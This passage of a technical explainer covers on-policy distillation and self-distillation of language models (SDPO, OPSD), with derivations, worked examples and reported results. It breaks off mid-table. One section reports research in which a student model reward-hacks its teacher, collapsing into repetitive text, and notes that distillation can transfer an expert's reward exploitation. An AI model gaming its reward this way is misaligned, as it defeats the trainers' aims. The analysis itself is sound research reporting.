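Minimising the divergence is therefore the same as maximising the average reward, log π_T(v | h), plus an entropy bonus. In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) use this result to treat the teacher as an implicit reward model.

The derivative of the divergence gives the token advantage. Differentiating log π adds the term Σᵥ ∇π(v | h), which is zero because the probabilities always add up to one. What remains is

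A student model π can be trained to match a teacher π_T by using the teacher's token probabilities as a reward. For the next-token distributions given the preceding text h, −∇KL(π‖π_T) equals the average of A(v) ∇ log π(v | h) over tokens v sampled from the student, where A(v) = log π_T(v | h) − log π(v | h). This is a policy gradient in which A(v) is the advantage of token v. The advantage is positive when the teacher gives the token a higher probability than the student does, and negative when the teacher gives it a lower one.

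This method is the policy gradient with a new advantage. It reuses the log-ratio from RLHF's KL penalty, with the teacher in place of the reference model. *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025), a post by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, notes that code that already has a KL penalty may need only a one-line change.

The derivation treats h as fixed, so each token gets credit only for its own probability under the teacher, regardless of the text that follows. Thinking Machines Lab found no benefit in practice from also counting a token's effect on later tokens.

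### One position, three tokens

Suppose only three tokens are possible. The last two columns of the table show how strongly training pushes each token's *logit*, the raw score that the model converts into a probability, up or down. The reverse KL is the divergence above, and the forward KL swaps its two distributions, giving KL(π_T‖π).

| Token | Student | Teacher | Reward | Advantage | Push, reverse KL | Push, forward KL |
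|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.61 | −1.10 | −0.42 | −0.40 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.36 | +0.85 | +0.38 | +0.40 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.30 | 0 | +0.04 | 0 |

The student's average reward is −1.30 and its entropy is 0.90, which add up to −0.40, the negative of the KL divergence. If the student always chose B, its average reward would rise to −0.36, but its entropy would fall to zero, for a total of −0.36. Matching the teacher exactly gives an average reward of −0.80 and an entropy of 0.80, for a total of zero, the best possible. The entropy bonus therefore keeps the student from choosing the teacher's most probable token every time.

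The average advantage over the student's own tokens equals minus the KL divergence, so it is never positive. Training therefore mostly lowers some tokens' probabilities more than others'. Token C's advantage of zero is above the average of −0.40, so its logit rises slightly.

The implementation that needs the least compute uses only the token that the student wrote. If that was A, the update uses the −1.10 and ignores the other two tokens. Over many rollouts, these updates average out to the reverse-KL column. A full-vocabulary implementation calculates the whole column at every position, which removes the noise from sampling a single token but requires the teacher's probabilities for more than 100,000 tokens. Some trainers compromise by using only the most probable tokens.

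### Forward and reverse KL

Both directions of the KL divergence are minimized when the student matches the teacher, but they favor different compromises when it cannot. Suppose the teacher gives two good tokens 49.5% each and a bad one 1%. One student gives 98% to the first good token and 1% to each of the others, while a second student gives each token a third. KL(teacher‖student) is lower for the second student, and KL(student‖teacher) is lower for the first.

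| Student | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 98%, 1%, 1% | 0.63 | 1.59 |
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.91 | 0.36 |

The reverse KL averages over the student's tokens and heavily penalises text to which the teacher gives a low probability. It therefore favours the first student, which has settled on one of the teacher's two options. The forward KL averages over the teacher's tokens and heavily penalises leaving any of them out, so it favours the second student, even though that student picks the bad token a third of the time. Robert and Qader warn that the reverse KL can reduce the variety of a model's answers.

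The choice of divergence may depend on what follows distillation. *RL Starts before RL* (2026) found the forward KL preferable when reinforcement learning came next, and suggests that retained uncertainty may help the later training. Distillation improved the final result even when its immediate gain in accuracy was small. Using the student's rollouts worked better than using the teacher's under both divergences.

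### Thinking Machines' results

Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on a larger reasoning model's answers to 400,000 prompts, which brought it to 60% on AIME 2024. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation, with Qwen3-8B as the teacher, then raised the score to 70%. From the trend in the fine-tuning results, the company estimated that reaching 70% by fine-tuning alone would take about 2 million prompts.

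Distillation took about 1.7 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, half of them for the teacher's scoring. The extra fine-tuning would take 1.5 × 10²¹ operations if a dataset of answers already existed, or 4.9 × 10²¹ if the teacher had to write the answers first. The company bases its claim that distillation takes 9 to 30 times less compute on these figures. The comparison relies on an extrapolated fine-tuning run and leaves out the compute used to train the teacher.

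A second experiment compared distillation with reinforcement learning more directly. The company trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the result as a teacher for a fresh copy of the base model. Trained by distillation, the copy matched its teacher in fewer than ten steps, and the company estimates that this took 50 to 100 times less computation. Because the method relied on a teacher already trained with reinforcement learning, the experiment shows how little computation one model needs to pass on what it has learned, but gives little evidence about how much the original learning requires.

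In another test, training on 5,120 attempts at a single calculus problem brought the student close to its teacher's AIME score. The teacher's probabilities provide a target for every token even when the student solves such a problem every time.

Distillation can also restore lost skills. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on a mixture of company documents and chat data raised its score on questions about the documents from 18% to 36%, but lowered its score on an instruction-following test from 85% to 79%. Then distilling from the original Qwen3-8B raised the instruction-following score back to 83% and the document score to 41%.

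### How developers use it

Thinking Machines Lab took its recipe from Alibaba's Qwen3 report (2025). Starting from a model that scored 55.0% on AIME 2024, the Qwen team reached 67.6% with 17,920 GPU hours of reinforcement learning and 74.4% with 1,800 GPU hours of on-policy distillation.

By 2026, several developers were using the method to combine specialised models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training a separate expert for each domain with fine-tuning and GRPO, then distilling more than ten of them into one student. This replaced the stage in which DeepSeek's previous model had trained on all domains together. *Kimi K3*, a set of notes on the technical report for Moonshot AI's model of that name, describes training nine experts that differ in domain and reasoning effort, then merging them in the same way. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues,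 2026) also lists Zhipu's GLM-5 among the models trained with on-policy distillation.

In *MOPD*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Xiaomi give the most detailed comparison. They started with a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-30B-A3B and trained three experts from it, in mathematics, instruction-following and software engineering. They then distilled the experts back into the starting model, using the matching expert as the teacher for each prompt. On a scale where the starting model scores 0 and the experts score 1, the student reached 0.94, compared with 0.88 for reinforcement learning on all three domains together. Some of the underlying differences are small. For instance, on a software benchmark that each model attempted once, the student scored 50.4% and the model trained by reinforcement learning on all three domains scored 48.8%.

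Xiaomi also used the method for MiMo-V2-Flash, a 309-billion-parameter model. The student matched or beat its teachers on five of seven benchmarks and fell short by 0.8 and 2.2 points on the other two. Scoring added almost no time because the teachers processed finished rollouts while the student was still generating others.

The developers disagree about how much of the teacher's distribution to use. According to *Replay, Don't Resample* (2026), Kimi K3's training used the teacher's probabilities only for the tokens the student wrote. DeepSeek used the full vocabulary because it found estimates from the written token alone noisy and often unstable. Ma and colleagues found that using the written token alone worked at least as well as using the teacher's 64 most probable tokens, as long as teacher and student came from the same starting model, but they limited each advantage to between −5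 and 5. Without a limit, a token with a probability of 50% under the student and 0.01% under the teacher would get an advantage of −8.5.

In these mergers, the verifiers, tests and judges used to train the experts still influence the student through the experts' token probabilities. If an expert learned to exploit its reward, distillation would probably teach the student to do the same.

### Can the student exploit the teacher?

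Thinking Machines Lab calls the reverse KL "unhackable" because a low divergence always means behaviour that is probable under the teacher. This is true at the optimum, where the two models' predictions agree on every text the student can produce, so the student behaves exactly like its teacher. Training never quite reaches that point, however, so it matters which of the student's tokens get the highest advantages along the way.

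Cui and colleagues compared a successful case with one that Li and colleagues had found to fail. In the successful case, the student was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and the teacher was JustRL-1.5B, the same model after reinforcement learning. In the failed case, Qwen3-4B taught Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The table shows results on the AIME problems from 2024 to 2026. "Cut off" is the share of responses that reached the length limit, which was 16,384 tokens in the successful case and 8,192 in the failed one.

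| Model | Accuracy | Average length (tokens) | Cut off | Severe repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL-1.5B (teacher) | 39.3% | 9,300 | 13.8% | 0% |
| Its student, before | 20.9% | 11,190 | 12.5% | 0% |
| Its student, after | 37.1% | 9,720 | 16.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B (teacher) | 19.6% | 3,090 | 2.1% | 0% |
| Its student, before | 0.2% | 1,180 | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Its student, after | 5.4% | 8,160 | 99.4% | 38.0% |

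The second student became slightly more accurate, but nearly all its responses reached the length limit, and more than a third were severely repetitive. The teacher almost never wrote such text. The training loss fell smoothly in both cases, so the problem was not visible from the loss.

The problem was visible before training began. Cui and colleagues divided the untrained students' responses into ten groups by average advantage. With JustRL-1.5B as the teacher, responses with higher advantages were more often correct and tended to be shorter. With Qwen3-4B as the teacher, responses in the top group were almost never correct, and they were the longest and most repetitive. Larger Qwen3 teachers, with 8 and 30 billion parameters, showed a similar pattern. Cui and colleagues therefore call the collapse reward hacking.

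A teacher can give repetition a high score because it predicts each token from the text before it. Suppose the student has already written the same sentence three times, and has a 70% chance of repeating it and a 30% chance of stopping. Writing it a fourth time is the most likely continuation of such a text, so the teacher might give it 95%. Repeating then has an advantage of log(0.95/0.70) = +0.31, and stopping has one of log(0.05/0.30) = −1.79. Training therefore makes the student less likely to leave the loop, even though the teacher would rarely have started it. The token that began the loop may get a negative advantage, but it is only one of thousands of tokens.

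The same weakness affects ordinary mistakes. Thinking Machines Lab shows a student treating a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic, without considering that they melt. The teacher's probabilities penalised the phrases that led the student to this mistake but not the wrong final answer, because that answer followed predictably from the earlier text. This helps locate the error, but it also means that the teacher and student can agree closely on text that follows from an error.

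*Escaping the KL Agreement Trap in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) provides more evidence that late agreement is a poor signal. Its method cuts off a rollout once the teacher's and student's predictions become very similar. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, this reduced training time from 12.3 to 5.2 hours. Adding the removed text back into training lowered accuracy, especially when the text came from after the period of agreement.

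### Do new problems become solvable?

Cui and colleagues also asked what the successful students had learned. They drew 256 responses to each of the 90 AIME problems from the original student and from two trained versions, one taught by JustRL-1.5B and one by DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, which also came from the student's starting model. The trained students were far better with only one attempt, but the original caught up as the number of attempts grew.

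In ten cases, a trained student had solved a problem that the original had not. The researchers drew another 768 responses from the original for these problems and checked solutions by hand. In seven cases, the original solved the problem in the extra attempts. In two more, it had already solved the problem, but the automatic checker had missed the solution. In the last case, the trained student had reached the right answer by invalid reasoning, so no problem remained that only a trained student could solve.

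The search deliberately favored the original student. Only the original got extra attempts, and the manual checks could only add to its total or subtract from the trained students' totals. The final counts of solvable problems, 73 for the original and 65 and 63 for the trained versions, therefore exaggerate any loss, as Cui and colleagues acknowledge. They found no clear case of a newly solvable problem among the 90. Both teachers also started as the same model as the student, so a teacher with different knowledge might give a different result.

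Distillation can make a model much more likely to produce solutions already within its reach, even if it adds no new ones. With JustRL-1.5B as the teacher, the success rate rose on 90.6% of the problems that the original model could already solve, by an average of 22.6 points. This helps a user who asks only once, whereas a correct answer that appears once in a thousand attempts is of little use without a way to recognise it.

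### Masking and warm-up

If the collapse comes from reinforcing bad responses, removing those responses from the update should prevent it. Cui and colleagues tested this by *masking* every response that reached the length limit, so it contributed nothing to training. They kept the teacher, the data and the other settings unchanged. The student produced longer responses at first, but then recovered.

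Masking raised average accuracy on four competition benchmarks from 10.2% to 13.2% with the 4-billion-parameter teacher, from 10.4% to 10.9% with the 8-billion one, and from 10.5% to 13.1% with the 30-billion one. The gain with the 8-billion teacher is too small to mean much, and accuracy with that teacher fell on two of the four benchmarks. With the 4-billion teacher, masking left only about 10% of the responses to train on.

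The other remedy was a *warm-up*, in which the student first learns from responses written by the teacher. Li and colleagues had proposed this and used 200,000 such responses. After the warm-up, the student rarely produced repetitive text, so on-policy distillation had little of it to reinforce. This student reached the highest average, 16.4%, but it also started from a stronger model.

The student in Thinking Machines Lab's main experiment also had a warm-up, having already learned from 400,000 examples. In the company's comparison with reinforcement learning, the teacher was a trained copy of the student. The company therefore tested its claim where collapse seems least likely. Masking, like the format checks used with process reward models, only prevents failures that someone has already recognised. If a student found some short, fluent kind of text with a high advantage, the mask would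 not block it.

### Is distance the real cause?

Li and colleagues attribute failures like this one to a mismatch in how the two models reason. They measure how well the models match by *overlap*, the share of the student's most probable next tokens that are also among the teacher's. Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned more from a base model trained with GRPO than from Qwen3-4B, although the two teachers had similar benchmark scores. The GRPO-trained teacher started with higher overlap. Overlap rose from 72% to 91% in a successful run with another pair of models but stagnated in failing runs.

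Ma and colleagues found a similar effect when they replaced their own mathematics expert with the much stronger Qwen3-235B-A22B. The initial divergence per token rose from about 0.04 to 0.19. The student's score on AIME 2026 fell from 54.5% before distillation to 51.6%, whereas the original expert had raised it to 65.3%. Using the teacher's 64 most probable tokens provided more detail but didn't stabilize training, which collapsed at around step 18, and accuracy ended below 1%.

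The two explanations are partly compatible. A distant teacher more often scores text unlike its own, which may be why its scores go wrong. But distance alone cannot explain Cui and colleagues' result, because masking reversed the collapse without changing the teacher or the initial student. The warm-up is less informative because it both brings the student closer to the teacher and removes repetitive text.

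Longer responses make the problem worse. Li and colleagues cut long student responses at different points and let the teacher finish them. After 1,000 tokens of the student's text, the teacher's accuracy was 37 points higher than the student's, but after 16,000 tokens it was only 2 points higher. In training, responses of 3,000 to 7,000 tokens worked best. With a limit of 15,000 tokens, instability began at the end of the responses and spread towards the beginning. This is a concern for agents, whose rollouts can be much longer.

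### Writing well and scoring well

A teacher's benchmark score measures its performance when it generates the text itself. Distillation depends on the teacher's predictions for text that the student wrote, including kinds the teacher would never produce. RLHF similarly requires its reward model to evaluate text written by the model being trained.

Li and colleagues used JustRL-1.5B as the student and showed how far the two abilities can diverge. When the teacher was the weaker model that JustRL-1.5B had started from, the student lost everything it had gained from reinforcement learning. It fell to about the same level when the teacher was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, even though that model scores slightly higher on benchmarks than JustRL-1.5B. The larger teacher came from the same model family as the smaller one and apparently made nearly the same predictions on the student's text.

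Sorting a sample of the student's responses by advantage, as Cui and colleagues did, takes little compute and can help check a teacher before training. This check would have exposed the problem with Qwen3-4B, but it misses some bad matches. Li and colleagues applied a similar test to two teachers of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. JustRL-1.5B gave a random correct response a higher average advantage than a random wrong one 73% of the time, and the 7-billion-parameter model did so 75% of the time. The student closed more than 80% of the gap to JustRL-1.5B but learned nothing from the larger model. Li and colleagues suspect that the larger model's token advantages pointed in conflicting directions and cancelled out in the update, but they have not tested this.

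## Self-distillation: the model re-scores its own answer after seeing feedback

On-policy distillation needs a teacher that predicts better than the student, but a developer training the strongest model available has no such teacher. Self-distillation instead uses a copy of the student as the teacher and gives it extra information, such as an error message or a correct solution. The copy often predicts the next token better with this information than the student does without it, so the trainer can use the difference between their predictions as a reward for each token.

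The extra text is *privileged information*, which the teacher has during training but the student will not have in use. Robert and Qader trace the idea to a 2009 theory by Vapnik and Vashist, in which such information helps a learner, for instance by marking which examples are difficult, but plays no part in its final decisions. Self-distillation is likewise meant to produce a student that writes better answers without the error message or the solution.

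### How SDPO works

Hübotter and colleagues published Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO) in January 2026. One round of training has five steps:

1. The policy writes a group of responses to a prompt, usually eight.
2. A verifier or programming environment checks each response and returns feedback.
3. For each response, the trainer builds a second prompt from the question, the feedback and an instruction to solve the question correctly. It then attaches the original response, unchanged, as if the model had written it in reply to this new prompt.
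4. The same model, now acting as the *self-teacher*, computes its next-token probabilities at every position of that response. It writes nothing new.
5. The trainer moves the student's probabilities, computed without the feedback, towards the self-teacher's.

With x for the question, f for the feedback and y for the response, the loss is

L = Σₜ KL(π(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ‖ π(· | x, f, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)).

The trainer treats the second distribution as a constant. Otherwise the model could also lower the loss by learning to ignore the feedback, which would make the two distributions equal without improving any answers. The advantage of a token v at position t is

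Aₜ(v) = log [π(v | x, f, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) / π(v | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)].

This is the same advantage as in on-policy distillation, except that the informed copy replaces the stronger teacher. Computing it takes one more pass over each response than GRPO needs, and that pass takes much less time than generating the response.

The feedback depends on which responses in the group passed. If a response failed but another one passed, the self-teacher gets the passing response as a correct solution. If none passed, it gets the environment's output, such as an error message. If the response itself passed, the self-teacher gets that same response as the correct solution. It can then predict the text almost word for word, so a token's probability might rise from 50% to 98%, for an advantage of +0.67. Passing responses therefore become more probable, much as they do under GRPO.

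The verifier's verdict still matters in SDPO because it determines which text goes into the second prompt. If every response in a group fails and the environment returns only "fail", the second prompt adds almost nothing to what the student already had. SDPO can learn from a group with no successful responses only when the environment explains the failures.

### A worked example: "Don't include n"

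Hübotter and colleagues illustrate the method with a request for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. Qwen3-8B answered with `return list(range(1, n + 1))`, and the feedback was "Don't include n." Python's `range` excludes its second argument, so deleting `+ 1` corrects the answer. The probabilities below are invented but follow the pattern in the paper.

| Token written | Probability without feedback | Probability with feedback | Advantage |
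|---|---|---|---|
| `range` | 0.90 | 0.88 | −0.02 |
| `n` | 0.95 | 0.93 | −0.02 |
| `+` | 0.90 | 0.10 | −2.20 |
| `1` | 0.99 | 0.90 | −0.10 |
| `))` | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |

Almost all of the penalty falls on the plus sign. The `1` after it is just as wrong, but it gets little of the penalty because `1` is the natural continuation of `n +`, even for a model that has seen the feedback. GRPO would give all five tokens the same advantage.

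The self-teacher also has a prediction for what should have come instead of the plus sign:

| Candidate after `n` | Without feedback | With feedback | Advantage | Push on the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `+` | 0.90 | 0.10 | −2.20 | −0.36 |
| `)` | 0.06 | 0.84 | +2.64 | +0.27 |
| all others | 0.04 | 0.06 | +0.41 | +0.09 |

Training on this whole distribution makes the closing bracket more probable, even though the student never wrote it. An update based only on the written token would make the plus sign less probable without identifying what should replace it.

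### An evaluator inside the policy

SDPO has a learned evaluator, although its abstract accurately describes the method as working "without any external teacher or explicit reward model" (Hübotter and colleagues). The environment reports that the function should leave out n, and a neural network then determines which tokens contributed to the error and by how much. Hübotter and colleagues acknowledge this when they describe every language model as implicitly a process reward model once it has rich feedback.

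Accurate feedback can therefore still produce a bad update. Suppose the model misreads "Don't include n" as an objection to the variable's name. It would then lower the probability of `n` but not that of `+ 1`, and training would teach the policy to rename its variable. A verifier that runs the program gives much less detail, but it cannot make this mistake.

The student and the self-teacher also share most of their misconceptions, and only the feedback makes their predictions differ. If the feedback does not address a mistake, the self-teacher will probably score that mistake favorably for the same reason the student made it.

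### Keeping the self-teacher stable

If the self-teacher is always the current model, every update to the student also changes its evaluator. Hübotter and colleagues therefore slow the self-teacher down in one of two ways. An *exponential moving average* keeps a second set of parameters θ′ and moves it a small step towards the student's parameters θ after each update:

θ′ ← (1 − α)θ′ + αθ.

With α = 0.01, the initial parameters still make up about 40% of the average after 90 updates. The alternative is a *trust region*, which limits how far the self-teacher's predictions can move from those of the initial self-teacher. It mixes the initial predictions q₀ with the current ones q, and rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to one:

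q_mixed(v) ∝ q₀(v)^(1 − α) × q(v)^α.

Suppose the probability of one of two possible tokens rises from 10% under the initial self-teacher to 90% under the current one. With α = 0.01, the mixture gives that token a probability of 10.4%. The average needs memory for another copy of the model, while the trust region needs another pass over each response.

The table shows accuracy on programming problems over the first 90 steps of training.

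| Self-teacher | Best accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Current model | 36.1% | 29.8% |
| Frozen initial model | 48.8% | 44.4% |
| Moving average | 49.3% | 45.3% |
| Trust region | 50.6% | 45.6% |

Training eventually diverged when the current model was its own teacher. The other three teachers, one frozen and two moving, had similar scores, so most of the benefit came from not letting the teacher follow the student immediately. The two moving teachers did slightly better than the frozen one, a difference that is clearer in the average score than in the best score.

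In *When Should the Teacher Move?*, Guo, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested more schedules by training Qwen3-8B on chemistry questions. When they copied the student into the teacher after every step, responses grew past 8,000 tokens by step 10, and the run had to stop soon afterwards. Copying every 50 steps gave the best accuracy after 100 steps, 75.5%, compared with 69.7% for a frozen teacher and 71.3% for a moving average. In a 300-step run, however, training on the same schedule collapsed at step 189 and ended at 0% accuracy.

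Guo and colleagues explain that if the student is copied into the teacher on a fixed schedule, a copy can be made while the student is drifting, and the teacher then reinforces the drift. Their method copies the student only if its reward has improved and its longest responses have not become unusually long. It updated the teacher three times in 300 steps and finished at 80.6%. They attribute the benefit to long periods with a frozen teacher, but copying every 3 steps gave 67.3% and copying every 20 gave 62.9%, so longer freezes did not always help.

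To save memory, SDPO keeps only the student's K most probable tokens at each position and combines all the rest into a single "tail" entry, like the last row in the example above. Comparing Qwen3's full distributions over a response of 8,192 tokens would take 1.2 billion values each from student and teacher. The coding experiments used K = 20 and the science experiments K = 100. Without the tail entry, the loss would leave out any probability that the self-teacher moved to tokens outside the student's top K.

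The coding experiments used the reverse KL, as in the formula for the loss. The science experiments used the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which compares each distribution with the average m of the two:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m).

The Jensen–Shannon divergence cannot exceed log 2, or about 0.69, so a single position cannot dominate the update. At the plus sign in the example, it is 0.39, while the reverse KL is 1.80.

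### Results with only pass or fail

Hübotter and colleagues first tested SDPO in environments that returned no explanations, so the only feedback was a passing response from the same group. The tasks were answering undergraduate-level multiple-choice questions in four sciences and choosing the correct call to a software tool. The table gives the best accuracy, in percent, within five hours of training.

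| Task | Qwen3-8B, GRPO | Qwen3-8B, SDPO | Olmo3-7B, GRPO | Olmo3-7B, SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 74.5 | 80.9 | 56.7 | 80.0 |
| Physics | 72.7 | 75.6 | 63.3 | 66.1 |
| Biology | 59.9 | 56.8 | 55.8 | 52.8 |
| Materials science | 77.1 | 78.4 | 75.0 | 79.1 |
| Tool use | 67.7 | 68.5 | 65.0 | 62.1 |

The paper reports an overall accuracy of 70.2% for SDPO and 66.6% for GRPO (the column averages are 70.0% and 66.8%). Chemistry accounts for about nine-tenths of the difference. On the other four tasks, SDPO leads by an average of only 0.4 points. The largest gap, 23.3 points for Olmo3 on chemistry, shrinks to 12.3 points when each method uses its best settings for that task.

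SDPO learned faster than GRPO in several cases. On chemistry, Olmo3 trained with SDPO took 50 minutes to reach the accuracy it had after five hours with GRPO. SDPO's responses were also about a third as long as GRPO's, on average.

A later reproduction found a similar pattern. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, trained Qwen3-8B on each of the same five tasks for 200 steps, with four runs of each method. On the task each model was trained on, SDPO averaged 66.1% and GRPO 67.0%. SDPO was clearly better on chemistry (77.7% against 68.9%) and clearly worse on tool use (53.5% against 66.3%). Training on any of the sciences with SDPO lowered accuracy on the other tasks.

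### Results with error messages

Programming suits SDPO better, because a failed program usually produces an error message or a list of failed tests. Hübotter and colleagues used the 131 contest problems that LiveCodeBench, a regularly updated coding benchmark, collected between February and May 2025. After 80 steps, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 27.9% to 48.8% with SDPO and to 41.2% with GRPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many responses.

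The model was trained and evaluated on the same 131 problems, so these scores do not measure how well it solves new ones. Training used a random half of each problem's validation tests, so only the other half was new at evaluation. The paper notes that SDPO's score exceeds Claude Sonnet 4's public leaderboard score of 40.5%, but Claude had not been trained on these problems with feedback from their tests.

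Adhinarta and colleagues separated the two questions by training on half the problems and testing on the other half. The table shows the change in accuracy after 200 steps, in percentage points.

| Model | GRPO, new problems | SDPO, new problems | SDPO, training problems with new tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +3.7 | −2.5 | +18.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | +4.9 | −0.5 | +17.2 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +2.6 | −9.9 | +16.7 |

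The model trained with SDPO usually wrote programs that passed the unseen tests for its training problems, so it had learned to solve those problems and not just to pass the visible tests. It had not improved at programming contests in general, and it wrote fewer distinct solutions to each training problem than the model trained with GRPO.

The reproduction confirmed SDPO's lead on the training problems at step 80. GRPO caught up after about 160 steps with both Qwen3 models, but SDPO stayed ahead with Olmo. The training set had only about 65 problems, and a larger one might help SDPO generalise, but GRPO trained on the same set and did improve on new problems. The original paper's 7.6-point lead is therefore good evidence that SDPO learns a fixed set of problems quickly, but weak evidence of better programming ability.

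### Dense credit or better information?

SDPO differs from GRPO in two ways: it uses more information about each response, and it gives each token its own advantage. Hübotter and colleagues separated these effects on the coding problems with three versions:

- The *logit-level* version assigns an advantage to each of the 100 most probable tokens at every position.
- The *token-level* version assigns one only to the most probable token at each position.
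- The *sequence-level* version averages the advantages over the response and gives every token the same value. In the first table of the `range` example, each of the five tokens would get −0.47.

The logit-level version did best, followed by the token-level and then the sequence-level one. Even the sequence-level version clearly beat GRPO, although its credit is no denser than GRPO's. Part of the benefit therefore comes from the feedback itself, and a developer could get that part with a single score per response.

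The paper also compares different kinds of feedback. The first column of figures shows how often the self-teacher solved the problems when it wrote its own answers before training. The second shows how often its new answer produced the same environment output as the student's attempt. The third shows the student's accuracy after up to 60 training steps.

| Feedback | Self-teacher before training | Same output as before | Student after training |
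|---|---|---|---|
| Environment output | 32.5% | 13.7% | 39.9% |
| Passing response from the group | 42.4% | 12.1% | 42.6% |
| Both kinds | 42.5% | 10.1% | 48.3% |
| Both kinds, plus the student's attempt | 39.3% | 30.0% | 44.5% |

Adding error messages to passing responses hardly changed the self-teacher's accuracy, but it raised the student's by 5.7 points. This fits the earlier finding that a teacher's ability to write answers is a poor predictor of how useful its scores are. Showing the self-teacher the student's attempt made results worse, because the self-teacher then tended to repeat that attempt. The student's predictions also became less varied.

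The form of the feedback may matter as much as its content. *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026) found that a critique that followed the student's own steps worked 5.27 points better than a reference solution.

A trainer could also use feedback more directly by having the model write a corrected answer and training the student on it. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) develops such a method, using the model's second attempts to improve its first ones. When Hübotter and colleagues fine-tuned the student on the self-teacher's successful answers, it reached 42.7% on the coding problems, compared with 48.8% for SDPO. Fine-tuning also required twice as many generated responses as SDPO, because both the student and the self-teacher had to write answers.

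Self-distillation depends on the model's ability to understand feedback in its prompt. With Qwen3, SDPO's lead over GRPO grew from slight at 0.6 billion parameters to 7.6 points at 8 billion. With the older and weaker Qwen2.5-1.5B, SDPO did worse than GRPO. Adding some of GRPO's advantage term to SDPO's helped the smallest Qwen3 model. Hübotter and colleagues conclude that SDPO is mainly suitable for stronger models, and they warn that a model may learn nothing from uninformative or misleading feedback. They measured the trend with model size on the training problems, so it may not hold for new ones.

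### Learning while working on one problem

SDPO can also train a model on a single problem that someone wants solved, a form of *test-time training*. The model can learn from the error message after every failed attempt. GRPO cannot help because a pass/fail reward is zero until the first success, and by then the problem is solved.

Hübotter and colleagues selected 19 LiveCodeBench problems that Qwen3-8B, given 64 attempts, solved less than half the time. It solved nine of these, which they call very hard, less than 3% of the time. SDPO sampled 16 responses from the model, updated it and repeated this until it found a solution. The researchers compared SDPO with repeated sampling from the unchanged model, and with a long conversation in which the unchanged model got feedback on its earlier attempts. The table shows how often each method found a solution within 2,750 attempts.

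| Method | Very hard problems | All 19 problems |
|---|---|---|
| SDPO | 53.2% | 78% |
| Repeated sampling | 41.5% | 72.3% |
| Conversation with feedback | 35.6% | 68.4% |

The conversation could hold only 32,000 tokens of feedback, so it lost the earliest messages. SDPO has no such limit because it stores what it learns in the model's parameters. It solved one problem that neither of the other methods solved, finding its first solution after 321 attempts.

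The self-teacher also failed on most of these problems, with zero accuracy on nearly four-fifths of them after one round of feedback. Its scores can still help if they steer the student away from one error at a time, since recognising that a line caused a crash is much easier than writing the whole program.

The size of SDPO's advantage over repeated sampling is uncertain. According to the paper, SDPO needed about a third as many attempts to reach a 22% chance of solving a very hard problem. But averaged over the nine very hard problems, it needed 1,739 attempts and repeated sampling needed 2,180, counting each failure as 2,750 attempts. Repeated sampling was faster on eight of the 19 problems.

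The 41.5% for repeated sampling also rests on very few correct responses. The researchers estimated it from 2,944 responses per problem, and the figures for individual problems imply exactly one correct response on four of the nine very hard problems and none on the other five. One correct response in 2,944 gives an estimated 93% chance (2,750/2,944) of success within 2,750 attempts, and averaging four such problems with five zeros gives 41.5%. A correct response on one more or one fewer problem would have changed the result by about ten points.

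Another experiment suggests that the feedback does not always help. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) applied SDPO at test time to a 120-billion-parameter model writing GPU programs. The model scored 26.3% when the self-teacher saw the results of running the programs and 30.4% when it did not. The scores with feedback ranged from 18.8% to 35.6% across three runs, so the difference may not be a real loss, but there was no sign of a gain. These tasks had detailed numerical rewards, which may have made the written feedback redundant.

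### Showing the self-teacher a worked solution

Many mathematics datasets contain worked solutions, but GRPO uses them only to check the final answer. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduces On-Policy Self-Distillation (OPSD), which gives the self-teacher the whole solution. OPSD appeared within days of SDPO. Suppose the problem is to find the derivative of 3x² + 2x − 5 at x = 2. The student's prompt contains only the problem. The self-teacher's prompt also contains the solution, that the derivative is 6x + 2 and the answer is 14, and an instruction to solve the problem in its own way. The self-teacher then scores the student's response token by token, as in SDPO.

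Zhao and colleagues keep the self-teacher frozen at the initial model, which they found more stable. They also use the forward KL, which raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 36.7% to 43.9% after 50 steps. The reverse KL reached only 37.5% and the Jensen–Shannon divergence 36.9%. SDPO worked with both of these, so the best divergence seems to depend on the task and the teacher.

OPSD also limits how much any one vocabulary entry can add to the loss. For Qwen3-8B, the average divergence was 0.79 at words such as "wait", "so" and "maybe", but 0.06 at mathematical words. Without a limit, training would mainly have changed the student's style. In a test of the 1.7-billion-parameter model without the limit, accuracy fell.

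The researchers trained three Qwen3 models on problems from OpenThoughts, a public reasoning dataset. The table gives average accuracy on the mathematics competitions AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025.

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.1% | 61.2% | 61.8% |
| Fine-tuning on the solutions | 35.8% | 58.6% | 59.8% |
| GRPO, best scores in 500 steps | 37.7% | 62.7% | 64.0% |
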